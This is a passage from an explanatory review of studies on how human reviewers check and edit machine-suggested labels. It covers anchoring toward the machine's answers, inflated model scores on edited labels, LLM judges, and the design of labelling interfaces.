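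Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in rejections to effort, since rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it. Another possible reason is that some people looked for the right figure and found that the one on the screen was already correct. That would explain the fall in overcorrection even if nobody was avoiding work. If a team finds that the extra work discourages reviewers, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct the rejected ones.

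The other two conditions, whether the first three suggestions were right and whether people could earn a bonus, made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People who had just seen three wrong suggestions judged the next seven about as well as people who had seen three right ones. Three tables may be too few to build trust or suspicion, or people may have checked each figure afresh. The bonus was small and only one in ten people could get it, but money also can't help someone who doesn't understand the accounting rules.

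Time was also a poor guide to quality. People averaged 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, and they took equally long whether their answers were right or wrong. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower people did somewhat better after the regression controlled for their other characteristics. In a task like this, a manager who looks only for suspiciously fast answers would miss most of the errors.

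Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%. Participants scored only about ten points higher. Including the three unscored tables at the start, either 40% or 70% of the suggestions each participant saw were wrong, and few teams would deploy a detector with that error rate.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the same people would affect the accuracy of a better detector. If the four scored errors included one of each type (wrong year, wrong scope, slip and broken rule), people missed about a third of them. They must also have rejected about a third of the three right suggestions for overall accuracy to come out at 67%. BlackBerry's table, apparently one of the three, accounts for most of those rejections, and the rate for the other two would be around 10%. Even leaving BlackBerry out, these rates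 imply that people would spoil as many labels as they fixed if the detector were wrong about 13% of the time. Crowdworkers who raised the accuracy of this set from 43% to 67% would probably have lowered the accuracy of a detector that was right 95% of the time, unless they became much more reluctant to reject its suggestions once they noticed how good it was.

The experiment had no group that worked from scratch, so it can't show whether the suggestions misled anyone.

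### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the 2,784 people who checked the tables had answered six survey questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The invitation to the task didn't mention the survey.

People with more negative attitudes towards AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Attitudes still predicted accuracy in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and warn that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they check automated systems themselves. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, so an ordinary group of crowdworkers may lean towards accepting AI suggestions.

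The sceptics' advantage may come largely from the high error rate. They rejected more of both the right and the wrong suggestions, and their overcorrection rate was also higher. When most suggestions are wrong, rejecting more of them raises accuracy even if the person is no better at spotting errors. In a set with four wrong suggestions and three right ones, someone who rejects 10 percentage points more of both kinds gains 1.4 points of accuracy. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the same person loses 8 points.

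The result is good evidence that people who like AI let more of its errors through, but weak evidence that sceptics make better reviewers. If the detector is good, sceptics might do more damage. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes in advance and choosing a varied group of reviewers, which makes sense whether or not sceptics review better. The link is only a correlation, since researchers can't assign attitudes at random.

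### Professional translators reviewing earlier marks

*MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google paper by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), studied reviewers who marked the faults in machine translations of news articles and gave each fault a category and a severity. The reviewers were professional translators who regularly do this type of work, so they had more training and practice than crowdworkers who check ten tables. Each label here is a mark on a passage judged faulty, and a false mark is one on a passage with nothing wrong.

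After a first round of marking, the translators went through already marked texts and could delete, change or add marks. The earlier marks came from the same translator, a colleague or one of two automatic systems, built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Riley and colleagues didn't tell the translators where the marks came from. Eight people worked on translations from Chinese into English and ten on translations from English into German. Each cell in the table shows the Chinese–English figure first and the English–German figure second, both as percentages of the number of earlier marks.

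| Source of earlier marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 10.9 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 81.3 / 83.4 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another translator | 25.3 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
| Automatic system | 28.7 / 24.9 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 48.0 / 47.5 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

The translators kept fewer than half of the machine's marks unchanged, but they also deleted or changed about a third of their colleagues' marks and nearly a fifth of their own. They deleted the machine's marks only slightly more often than their colleagues'. The clearest difference was in the marks they changed. In many of these, the machine had found a fault, but the translator disagreed with the boundary, category or severity it assigned.

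A high rate of change doesn't mean that reviewers are catching errors at a high rate, because some changes are matters of taste. The count of changes also leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. *MedLexSp* (Campillos-Llanos, 2023) reports that annotators removed about 17% of the 56,343 marks that a medical dictionary had suggested in Spanish texts about clinical trials, but this figure doesn't show how many of the remaining marks were wrong.

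Riley and colleagues planted false error marks to test whether the translators trusted earlier marks too much. In one document per language pair, they picked one or two words at random in each segment, avoiding any passage that any of three translators had marked, and labelled them as a major error of a random category. To make the false marks less noticeable, they mixed them with the real marks of the translator who had marked the most errors.

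| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Riley and colleagues had expected translators to remove almost all of the false marks. A few people account for much of the shortfall. One English–German translator kept 78.8% of the false marks, while the median translator kept 13.5% in that language pair and 8.8% in the other. A team that looked only at the average would mistake one reviewer who was barely checking the earlier marks for a moderate problem spread over everyone.

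Some of the changed marks probably also belong with the failures. A false mark is still false after a translator changes its severity from major to minor. If these are counted, translators kept 13% to 18% of the false marks in some form in Chinese–English, and 25% to 29% in English–German.

These errors are also fairly easy to spot, because a major fault marked on two random words of a sound sentence looks odd. A real detector tends to mark words that are at least questionable, so people probably leave a larger share of its false marks uncorrected.

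Even so, the edited marks were better than marks made from scratch. Riley and colleagues had no settled reference labels, so they compared both kinds with marks that other translators had made and reviewed without the machine. The edited marks agreed more closely with this reference in every comparison but one, which was a tie. This can't be because both groups were swayed by the machine's suggestions, since the translators who made the reference never saw them. Starting from the machine's marks also saved a little time, 12% in Chinese–English and 2% in English–German.

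### Labels the detector never suggested

The formula for the error left after editing covers only labels that the detector suggested. Reviewers may also overlook labels that it missed, because they concentrate on the suggested ones and skim the rest. Fort, Ehrmann and Nazarenko (2009) describe a case of this in *Vers une méthodologie d’annotation des entités nommées en corpus ?*. In 499 records of biology papers, a program marked every gene and protein name that was in its dictionary, and two experts corrected the marks. Fort and colleagues report that the marks biased the experts towards correcting what was there, at the expense of looking for names that the dictionary lacked. They give no figures for the size of this effect.

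Three later studies do have figures, and in none of them did people who edited suggestions clearly miss more than people who worked from scratch:

| Study | Missed by the detector | Missed from scratch | Missed when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, names in French texts | 34.6% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Jonnagaddala and colleagues, pathology reports | about 15% | 4.5% and 5.9% | 5.6% |
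| Liu and colleagues, clinical notes | about 6.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The two rows on medical records are based on recall, so they can include labels that were in the right place but had the wrong boundary or category.

In *Automatic Named Entity Pre-Annotation for Out-of-Domain Human Annotation*, Rosset, Grouin and colleagues (2013) tested most directly whether annotators overlook what a detector misses. They took a detector trained on broadcast news and ran it on parliamentary debates and local newspapers, where it missed about a third of the entities it should have marked. Eight annotators worked on passages with and without its suggestions. Those who edited its suggestions found at least half of what it had missed and left slightly fewer omissions than those who started from nothing. Their rate of false marks was also lower, at 7.1% compared with 8.9%. Rosset and colleagues suggest this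 was because the detector missed so much that nobody could assume it had found everything.

The reference labels are somewhat biased towards the suggestions. Each was the majority vote of all eight annotators, six of whom had seen some type of suggestion for the passage. If most of those six overlooked a name because the detector had missed it, the name would be missing from the reference labels too, and no annotator would be marked wrong for omitting it.

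In the Australian pathology reports described earlier, the program missed about 15% of the identifying details marked in the version the second annotator reviewed. Jonnagaddala and colleagues found that the first annotator still missed 5.6% of the details in the final version after editing. That rate falls between those for the two batches labelled from scratch. The program was weakest on names and identification numbers, so many of the details it missed were ones a hospital most needs to hide.

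A detector that misses very little might be more dangerous, because reviewers have more reason to trust it. *Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* (Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these studies with a detector that good. An experienced health data analyst marked identifying details in 100 hospital notes from scratch, then in another 100 with the detector's suggestions. Recall rose from 0.976 to 0.989, while precision fell from 0.9985 to 0.9958.

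The published rates and totals imply that the analyst missed or mislabelled 17 of 697 details when working from scratch and 11 of 968 when given suggestions. Wrong marks rose from 1 to 4, but for anyone protecting patients' privacy, six fewer misses easily outweigh three more wrong marks. The detector had failed to mark about 6.5% of the details correctly on earlier notes. If it did as well on these, it left roughly 63 for the analyst to find or fix, and the analyst dealt with more than 50 of them.

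The study is too weak to settle the matter. Its one annotator did the notes without suggestions first and may have improved with practice, and the two sets of notes were different. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues made their reference labels by having two people review and correct the annotator's work. A name that the detector, the annotator and both reviewers missed would count as correctly unmarked. This problem affects omissions most, and it could easily hide the effect that Fort and colleagues described.

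Riley and colleagues found that translators who had not seen the machine's marks made 2.7 marks for every one the machine made. When translators edited the machine's marks instead, they ended up, after deletions and additions, with about 2.5 marks for every original machine mark in Chinese–English and 2.8 in English–German. They evidently kept looking for unmarked faults, and finished with about as many marks as they would have made alone.

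When they reviewed marks by another person instead, the total rose to about 3.6 on the same scale. Even people reviewing their own work added 30% to 41% more marks. A single pass by a professional misses many faults, and a machine that finds few is a poor substitute for a first human pass if the goal is to find them all.

People may do worse when they label in bulk. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 short texts with what each suggests about the speaker, such as the speaker's sex or diet. An expert later relabelled some of them. For eight of the nine labels, more than 90% of the labels the annotators applied were right, but they had often applied only about half of those needed. For instance, they missed "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), which a language model caught. The expert's subset concentrated on disagreements, so the annotators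 probably did better on the whole collection. Still, the pattern suggests using a detector to look for what people have missed, as well as having people check what the detector has marked.

### Experts and crowdworkers

None of these experiments gave the same planted errors to experts and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers caught 77% to 82% of the plain errors in emissions figures, and the translators deleted 71% to 82% of the false marks, but the tasks and planted errors were too different for the similarity to mean much. A better reason to pay for expertise is that the crowdworkers caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. Specialists in emissions accounting would presumably have caught many more, but nobody has tested them on those tables.

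Rosset and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Four of their annotators had done this type of work in previous years, and four were new to it and had just been trained. The figures below compare labelling from scratch with editing the fullest set of suggestions. The times are for an equal share of the text.

| | F1 from scratch | F1 when editing | Time from scratch | Time when editing |
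|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.748 | 0.791 | 109 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Novices | 0.682 | 0.742 | 152 minutes | 104 minutes |

With suggestions, the novices were almost as accurate as unaided experts and took about as long. The experts gained less accuracy but saved 64% of their time, against 32% for the novices, perhaps because they could quickly see whether a mark was right. In Fort and Sagot's part-of-speech experiment, by contrast, poor suggestions made the experienced annotator less accurate. The difference may be that Rosset's detector, though it missed many items, was right about 79% of the marks it made, and marks that are mostly right may do little to reduce an expert's accuracy.

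Individuals can differ by more than the gap between the groups. The translator who kept 78.8% of the false marks was a professional who did this work regularly, so knowing a reviewer's job title doesn't replace testing them.

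## How edited labels drift towards the machine's answers

A dataset can be biased even if the reviewer had a good reason to accept each label. Many items have more than one defensible label. If someone says in a conversation that a nurse explained the vaccine to them, the theme could be "health care providers" or "health education". A person labelling from scratch might pick either. A reviewer who sees one of them already on screen has little reason to change it, so the detector's choice almost always stays. In a small example of this, Fort and Sagot's experienced annotator made systematic errors when editing.

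Suggestions can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose people working from scratch split evenly between two labels on each of a group of borderline items, so any two of them agree half the time. If they instead see the detector's choice, which is right on half of these items, and 90% of them keep it, two reviewers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but the average reviewer will still be right only half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1).

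Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because a wrong suggestion pushes everyone who sees it towards the same error. If five people working from scratch each have a 30% chance of choosing the wrong label, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, so voting helps. But if a wrong suggestion leads each of them to choose that label 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time, which is worse than relying on one reviewer.

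### Grammar labels from two parsers

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this drift on 360 sentences (about 7,000 words) from essays by learners of English. Each word needed a part-of-speech tag, a *head* (the word it depends on) and a relation to that head. In "She reads books", for example, "books" is a noun that depends on "reads" as its object. Parsers find these heads and relations automatically.

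Five students at MIT did the labelling. They had two months of training and five months of experience with the same type of text. For each sentence, the researchers assigned the five students at random to these jobs:

- label the sentence from scratch
- review the labels that the first student had made
- review the output of the Turbo parser
- review the output of the RBG parser
- judge the three finished versions wherever they differed

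Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. To approve a word, they had to delete a mark beside it, so doing nothing didn't count as approval.

This gave three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers on each set. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the head and the relation right.

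| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Edited from Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Edited from RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers are almost tied on labels that a person started, but each beats the other by 3 to 4 points on labels edited from its own output. A team using edited labels to choose between them would pick whichever parser's output had been edited.

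Turbo also gains 2.1 points on the labels edited from RBG's output, even though the people who edited them never saw Turbo's answers. The two parsers give many of the same answers, so a reviewer who keeps one of RBG's labels often keeps Turbo's too. Averaged over both parsers, the total gain is 6.3 points, of which 2.5 come from answers they share and 3.9 from answers specific to one parser (the parts don't add up to the total because of rounding). Taking suggestions from a model other than the one being tested therefore reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

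A detector's score on labels edited from its own output is simply the share of its labels that reviewers left alone. With the detector's error rate *e*, the undercorrection rate *u* and the overcorrection rate *o* from the previous section,

score on its own edited labels = e·u + (1 − e)(1 − o)

The detector's true accuracy is 1 − e, so the score is too high whenever the wrong labels that reviewers accept outnumber the correct ones they change. In this experiment, Turbo's output conflicted with the labels started by a person on 17.7% of the words, but reviewers changed Turbo's labels on only 10.8%. Even if every change fell on one of those conflicts, reviewers left 39% of them in place. For RBG, the minimum is 32%.

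Some of the surviving labels may have been better than the person's. The student who judged each sentence didn't know where the versions came from, and usually preferred the one that began with a person:

| Human-started labels preferred over | Tags | Heads | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels edited from Turbo's output | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Labels edited from RBG's output | 57% | 61% | 58% |

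All of these preferences are statistically significant except the 57% for tags.

Most of the damage came from answers specific to one parser. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser gave, judges preferred the differing human-started label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved label, judges were almost evenly split on tags and relations (52% for each) but still preferred the human-started heads 58% of the time, a significant difference. Berzak and colleagues suggest having people review only the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This would avoid most of the worst labels, but the parsers would still gain from the answers they share.

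Editing inflated the scores more than it lowered the quality of the labels. The Turbo-edited and human-started versions gave 444 words different heads. If the judges were always right, the human-started version had the better head for about 124 more words than the edited version did, or less than 2% of all words. But editing raised Turbo's score for heads by 4.6 points.

In a separate experiment, Berzak and colleagues measured agreement between people who had never seen a machine's labels. Two students labelled 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank from scratch, and two others each reviewed one version. The two reviewed versions agreed on 95.7% of the tags. Automatic taggers had matched the Treebank's tags on more than 97% of words for over a decade, a higher rate than the agreement between these people. One possible reason is that annotators made the Treebank by correcting a program's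 tags, which may have made it more regular than independent work would be. But taggers trained on the Treebank also learn its conventions, so the higher rate isn't clear evidence of anchoring.

### Themes in conversations

Grammar has detailed rules, so a reviewer can often show that a label is wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested a task with much more room for interpretation. Crowdworkers read excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccines and the Covid pandemic, then chose the themes that applied from a list of 20. The published version lists 350 annotators, the figure used here. The preprint, the source of the detailed results below, lists 410.

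Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in every condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, each presented differently: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or themes already highlighted in the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1, an openly available model. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with conversations from Boston and a different set of themes.

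| Conversations | Suggestions | Seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, list | 84.4 |

The times give no sign that suggestions made people faster, but they don't prove that suggestions slowed anyone down, because people with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

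When annotators worked from scratch, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. This rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when they could see its suggestions. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not meaningfully reduce this effect. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form already had those themes highlighted. A project that judged its labels by agreement between annotators would have counted this as a success, and the annotators also felt more confident.

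These people were reading the excerpts. They failed 11.6% of the questions that checked their understanding, and suggestions made no significant difference to this rate. But the researchers had built those questions from excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, so the result is weak evidence of how people handle a plausible suggestion on a debatable excerpt.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against labels people made from scratch and 0.79 against labels people made while looking at its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. On a theme about trust and relationships with community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

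Someone studying the conversations would also get different results. People applied the theme "Basing decisions on data", one of the personal motives for getting vaccinated, to 4 of the 200 excerpts when they worked from scratch and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list, which made it as common as wanting to get back to normal.

It isn't clear whether 4 or 19 is closer to the truth. Someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues compared the edited labels with those of an unaided crowd whose members often disagreed, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was an improvement. The higher F1 is also unreliable, because GPT-4 helped create the labels it was scored on.

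### When editing does no harm

The best evidence in favour of editing comes from a Prague study, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), in which four annotators labelled heads and relations in Czech newspaper text, a task very similar to the one at MIT. For each of eight 1,250-word texts, two annotators labelled from scratch and the other two edited a parser's output. The pairs swapped roles from one text to the next, so each annotator used both methods without seeing the same text twice.

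For some texts, annotators could also run automatic checks for labels that broke the grammar rules, consult an existing analysis of each sentence's meaning, or do both. The table gives the percentage of words with the right head and relation.

| Extra support | From scratch | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Automatic checks | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Analysis of meaning | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Both | 96.8 | 96.6 |

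Any of the differences between the two columns could be due to chance. Labelling from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as editing. Mikulová and colleagues estimate that suggestions and both types of support would cut a single pass over two million words from about 5,400 hours to 3,400.

Editing also made the annotators agree with each other more. Without extra support, kappa for the relations was 0.96 when they worked from scratch and 0.99 when they edited the parser's output. Mikulová and colleagues think the parser's output may have raised agreement by influencing the annotators' judgements. The annotators' accuracy hardly changed, so even in this favourable case the rise in agreement was poor evidence that the labels were better.

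Suggestions may also help people who are being careless. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied people who judged whether a source passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-generated answer. People working from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o on 56% of passage-sentence pairs, while people who saw GPT-4o's label first matched it on 72%. The two groups worked on different topics, so anchoring may explain only part of the difference.

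The researchers then took a sample of 537 disagreements and had another person label them afresh:

| How the original person worked | New label matched GPT-4o | New label matched the original person |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% |
| Editing | 52% | 37% |

The original annotators sometimes missed support that was stated plainly in the middle or at the end of a passage. Their edits also seem to have made GPT-4o's labels worse overall, at least in the new annotator's opinion, because they changed right labels to wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones.

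This is evidence of careless work and overcorrection, but it can't rule out anchoring. Thakur and colleagues rechecked only the pairs on which the reviewer and GPT-4o disagreed. If GPT-4o was wrong and the reviewer accepted its label, the pair counted as an agreement and was never rechecked.

### Why Prague and MIT got different results

The studies probably disagree about quality largely because they used different amounts of human work. At MIT, one student labelled the text from scratch and another reviewed the labels, changing the head or relation of about 5% of the words, but only one student worked on each edited version. In Prague, one person made each version, whether from scratch or by editing. The Penn Treebank experiment described earlier also compared one person with one person, and editing gave fewer errors. These results are consistent if a person with a parser does at least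 as well as a person alone, but not as well as two people.

The extra review at MIT can't explain why each parser did best on labels edited from its own output. Both sets of edited labels had a single reviewer, and neither parser had an advantage on the human-started labels.

The accuracy of the suggestions also differed. On essays with grammatical errors, the parsers at MIT got about 82% of the words right, measured against the human-started labels. The Czech parser had scored about 91% on similar text, though some changes to the labelling rules lowered its accuracy in the experiment. If reviewers accept 39% of wrong suggestions and change no right ones, an 82% parser leaves errors in about 7% of the words and a 91% parser in 3.5%. The Czech annotators made errors on about 5.5% of the words when working from scratch without support. Compared with that rate, editing leaves more errors with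 the weaker parser and fewer with the stronger one.

Both teams used trained annotators to label the same kind of grammatical structure, so the task explains little of the difference between their results. The task may help explain why the drift was so much larger in Schroeder's experiment, where crowdworkers without specialist training chose among overlapping themes.

The Prague reference labels may have hidden a small loss of quality. The people who wrote the labelling guidelines compared all four annotators' versions of each text and settled the differences. Two of the annotators had seen the parser's output, so they had often both accepted a doubtful answer from it. A large loss would have been hard to hide, because the two annotators working from scratch would have disagreed with many of the parser's errors, and the guideline writers would have noticed.

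The Prague experiment also didn't test whether editing inflates the parser's score. Two datasets can be equally accurate and give very different scores, depending on which labels are wrong. Suppose that a detector is right on 910 of 1,000 labels, and that each dataset has 50 errors:

| Errors in the reference labels | Detector disagrees on | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 labels | 91% |
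| 50 detector errors that reviewers accepted | 40 labels | 96% |
| 50 human slips on labels the detector got right | 140 labels | 86% |

Random errors in labels made from scratch can make a detector look worse than it is, but they lower the scores of competing detectors by about the same amount, so the better one usually still scores higher. Edited labels favour the detector that supplied the suggestions, so they can change the ranking.

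### Checking answers after the fact

*Post-hoc verification* evaluates a detector by showing people its answers and asking whether they are acceptable. One reason to use it is that people make mistakes. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, tried it on *entity linking*, the task of finding names in a text and connecting each one to the right Wikipedia page. The usual scoring method counts an answer as wrong unless it exactly matches the reference label, even if a reader would find it reasonable.

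Researchers ran two entity-linking systems on eight standard datasets, then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the results. Workers could approve, replace or remove each link. They also checked the datasets' existing reference labels, presented in the same way as the systems' output. In total, they made about 167,000 judgements.

Both systems scored far higher than under exact matching. Workers also approved the systems' links about as often as the reference labels, and sometimes more often. The workers couldn't add missing links, but the systems found many that the reference labels lacked. A longer version of the paper from 2021 reports that the labels for one dataset, ACE2004, lacked nearly 65% of the links that workers had approved. Some of the systems' apparent errors were therefore probably correct links that the reference labels had omitted.

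An approval rate still doesn't measure accuracy. The longer version points out that people tend to accept whatever option they are shown, and that a verifiable answer isn't always the correct one. Three workers checked the links that both systems and the reference labels had in common, and more than 95% of these links were approved by at least two of the three. People had agreed much less when making links from scratch in an earlier project. But links that appear in all three sources are likely to be easy, and accepting them took less effort than finding them.

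Comparing the approval rates of the systems and the reference labels is more informative than either rate alone, because workers were equally tempted to accept both. For a single system, exact matching often gives a score that is too low, and post-hoc verification one that is too high. If the two scores are far apart, the result depends heavily on how much freedom the task allows, and someone needs to decide which answers should count before using the score to compare models.

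### Scoring a model on labels edited from its output

Labels that people edited from a model's output shouldn't be used to score that model or compare it with others. Careful review doesn't remove the problem, since the trained students at MIT had to approve every word and still kept many of the parsers' answers. Having people label a sample without seeing any suggestions avoids the problem. Edited labels may still be good for other purposes. For example, a hospital that wants to remove names from its records needs accurate labels, but it doesn't matter much if the few remaining errors came from the detector.

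Edited labels can also give an advantage to models that resemble the one that made the suggestions. In Schroeder's experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.44 when the reference labels came from people working from scratch and 0.62 when they came from GPT-4. Thakur and colleagues had a larger Llama model label the pairs on which GPT-4o and a person disagreed, and its labels matched GPT-4o's much more often than the person's. Today's models make fewer clear errors than GPT-4 did, so scores have less room to inflate on items with one right answer. On debatable items, a better model will still lean towards certain answers, and reviewers tend to keep them.

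Developers can't detect the bias just by counting the labels people changed. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool in which experts check a language model's assessment of whether a clinical trial's methods could have biased its results. The experts could change any part of the output and the developers could count the changes, but the developers acknowledge they can't rule out that the model influenced the answers the experts left alone. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls blind trust in a model's labels the "rubber-stamp effect" and recommends measuring it by comparing results based on human-approved labels with results based on fully manual ones.

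The problem has become more common as developers use language models as judges of other models' answers. If the judge and the system it grades work the same way, the result can be circular even before anyone edits a label. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes an entry in the TREC 2024 search evaluation that used the same labelling method as the automatic judge. The entry did consistently better under the automatic judgements than under the manual ones.

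Asking people to approve an AI judge's grades is a weaker check than it may seem. *RobustMAD* (2026) tests whether small AI models can inspect industrial products from photographs. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers for the open-ended questions, and people checked them. GPT-5 then graded the models' answers. People reviewed each grade alongside GPT-5's explanation and agreed with it 93.8% of the time. They might still have given quite different grades if they had graded the answers themselves.

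The results of *RobustMAD* show no obvious favouritism by the judge, GPT-5, towards its own model family. The smaller GPT-5 Nano averaged 2.73 out of 5, behind Gemini 3 Flash at 3.71 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B at 3.12. The researchers acknowledge that a judge may prefer its own style of answer, and they also tested Gemini 3 Flash as a second judge. Neither step shows what grades people would have given without seeing GPT-5's.

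*Tiny Moves* (2026) used a better check for its language-model judge. Two experts received the same instructions as the judge and looked for errors without seeing its answers or each other's. The researchers counted an error as present only if both experts had found it. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators likewise saw the model's labels only after making their own. Neither approach is cheap, and *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people grading long answers alone may interpret the criteria differently or overlook relevant information, as the annotators in Thakur's experiment did.

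That essay also describes how the bias can get back into the judge. Developers often add people's corrections to the judge's instructions as examples. If the reviewers saw the judge's scores first, some of those examples will repeat its original errors with a person's approval. The judge and the reviewers will then agree more often, and the developers may take this as proof that the corrections worked.

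Replacing the human reviewer with a second language model doesn't avoid anchoring either. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave language-model judges an earlier score or label as background information. In a test on human-labelled industry data, showing the judges a wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgements to the wrong label.

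## Designing the way people edit a label

Reviewers keep a machine's answer partly because keeping it takes less work than changing it, and the interface affects how much less. It can show the suggestion beside the item or in the answer field, show it early or late, and require one click or several to correct it. Most of these choices involve a tradeoff between saving the reviewer time and limiting the machine's influence on the label. Researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

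### Beside the item or already filled in

Showing a suggestion beside the item, where it has no effect until the reviewer picks it, may be only slightly safer than filling in the answer. Schroeder and colleagues found that reviewers agreed unanimously much more often when GPT-4's themes were already highlighted in the form, but a plain list beside the text also shifted most majority decisions towards GPT-4's choices.

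A short list of likely labels can still help people who would otherwise have to search through many. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had 54 experienced crowdworkers sort 79 messages to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". One group chose from an alphabetical list of all 21. The other two groups saw a detector's five most probable labels, with bars showing its confidence, and could click "View More" to see the rest.

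| | No suggestions | Weaker detector | Stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's first choice was right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right label was among its five | – | 86% | 94% |
| People's accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Seconds per message | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Seconds if the five were enough | – | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Seconds if they opened the full list | – | 14.7 | 18.4 |

The weaker detector's first choice was wrong more than half the time, but people who saw its five suggestions were significantly more accurate than people without suggestions. The list nearly always contained the right answer, and people were fairly good at finding it. A pre-filled field would have shown them only the first choice. The gain with the stronger detector just missed significance.

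People spent most of the time they saved with the short list searching the full one. They opened the full list for 29% of messages with the weaker detector and 17% with the stronger one, at least twice as often as the right label was missing from the five suggestions. The interface also sorted the full list by probability, so every label's position changed from one message to the next. Several people complained, and one used the browser's search function instead. Desmond and colleagues suggest keeping an alphabetical list on screen next to the suggestions, which would only take up screen space. At the speeds they measured, the group with the stronger detector would have saved no time if it had opened the full list for 19% of messages instead of 17%.

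### Pre-filled errors in translations

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators, all native speakers of German, to judge translations from English. Normally, a translator doing this job marks each faulty passage as a minor or major error, then scores the segment (18 words on average) from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a detector built on GPT-4 marked the errors first. The translator edited these marks and then chose the score without a suggestion.

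The researchers deliberately used a detector that marks too much, reasoning that a person can delete a false mark quickly but has to check the whole translation against the original to find an unmarked error. The detector made 1.51 marks per segment, while translators working alone made 0.45. Translators who edited the detector's marks ended up with an average of 1.63, more than three times the unaided figure.

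Some edits took much less work than others. Switching an error between major and minor took one click on the mark, and in about 12% of cases this was all the translator did. Moving or resizing a mark meant deleting it and drawing a new one. Moves made up between 13% and 23% of cases, depending on how far apart the old and new marks could be and still count as the same mark. This work was mostly wasted, because the position of a mark didn't affect the score. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling translators to leave a mark alone if it is roughly in the right place. That advice would be dangerous in the hospital example, where a mark on "Thomas" alone leaves the surname visible. A boundary that the reviewer can drag would be better there.

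The time saving looks very different depending on the unit:

| | Working alone | With pre-filled marks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds | 56% |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds | 10% |

Translators spent almost as long on each segment as before, but each segment had far more marks, so the time per mark fell. (The published 71 seconds per mark doesn't follow from the other published averages, since 58 seconds per segment divided by 0.45 marks per segment is 129, but the explanation holds with either figure.) Time per mark is a poor basis for a budget because a detector can lower it just by adding marks. If it adds a doubtful mark to every segment and translators keep them all, time per mark falls even though nobody finishes earlier. A team paying for a fixed set of translations would save about 10%.

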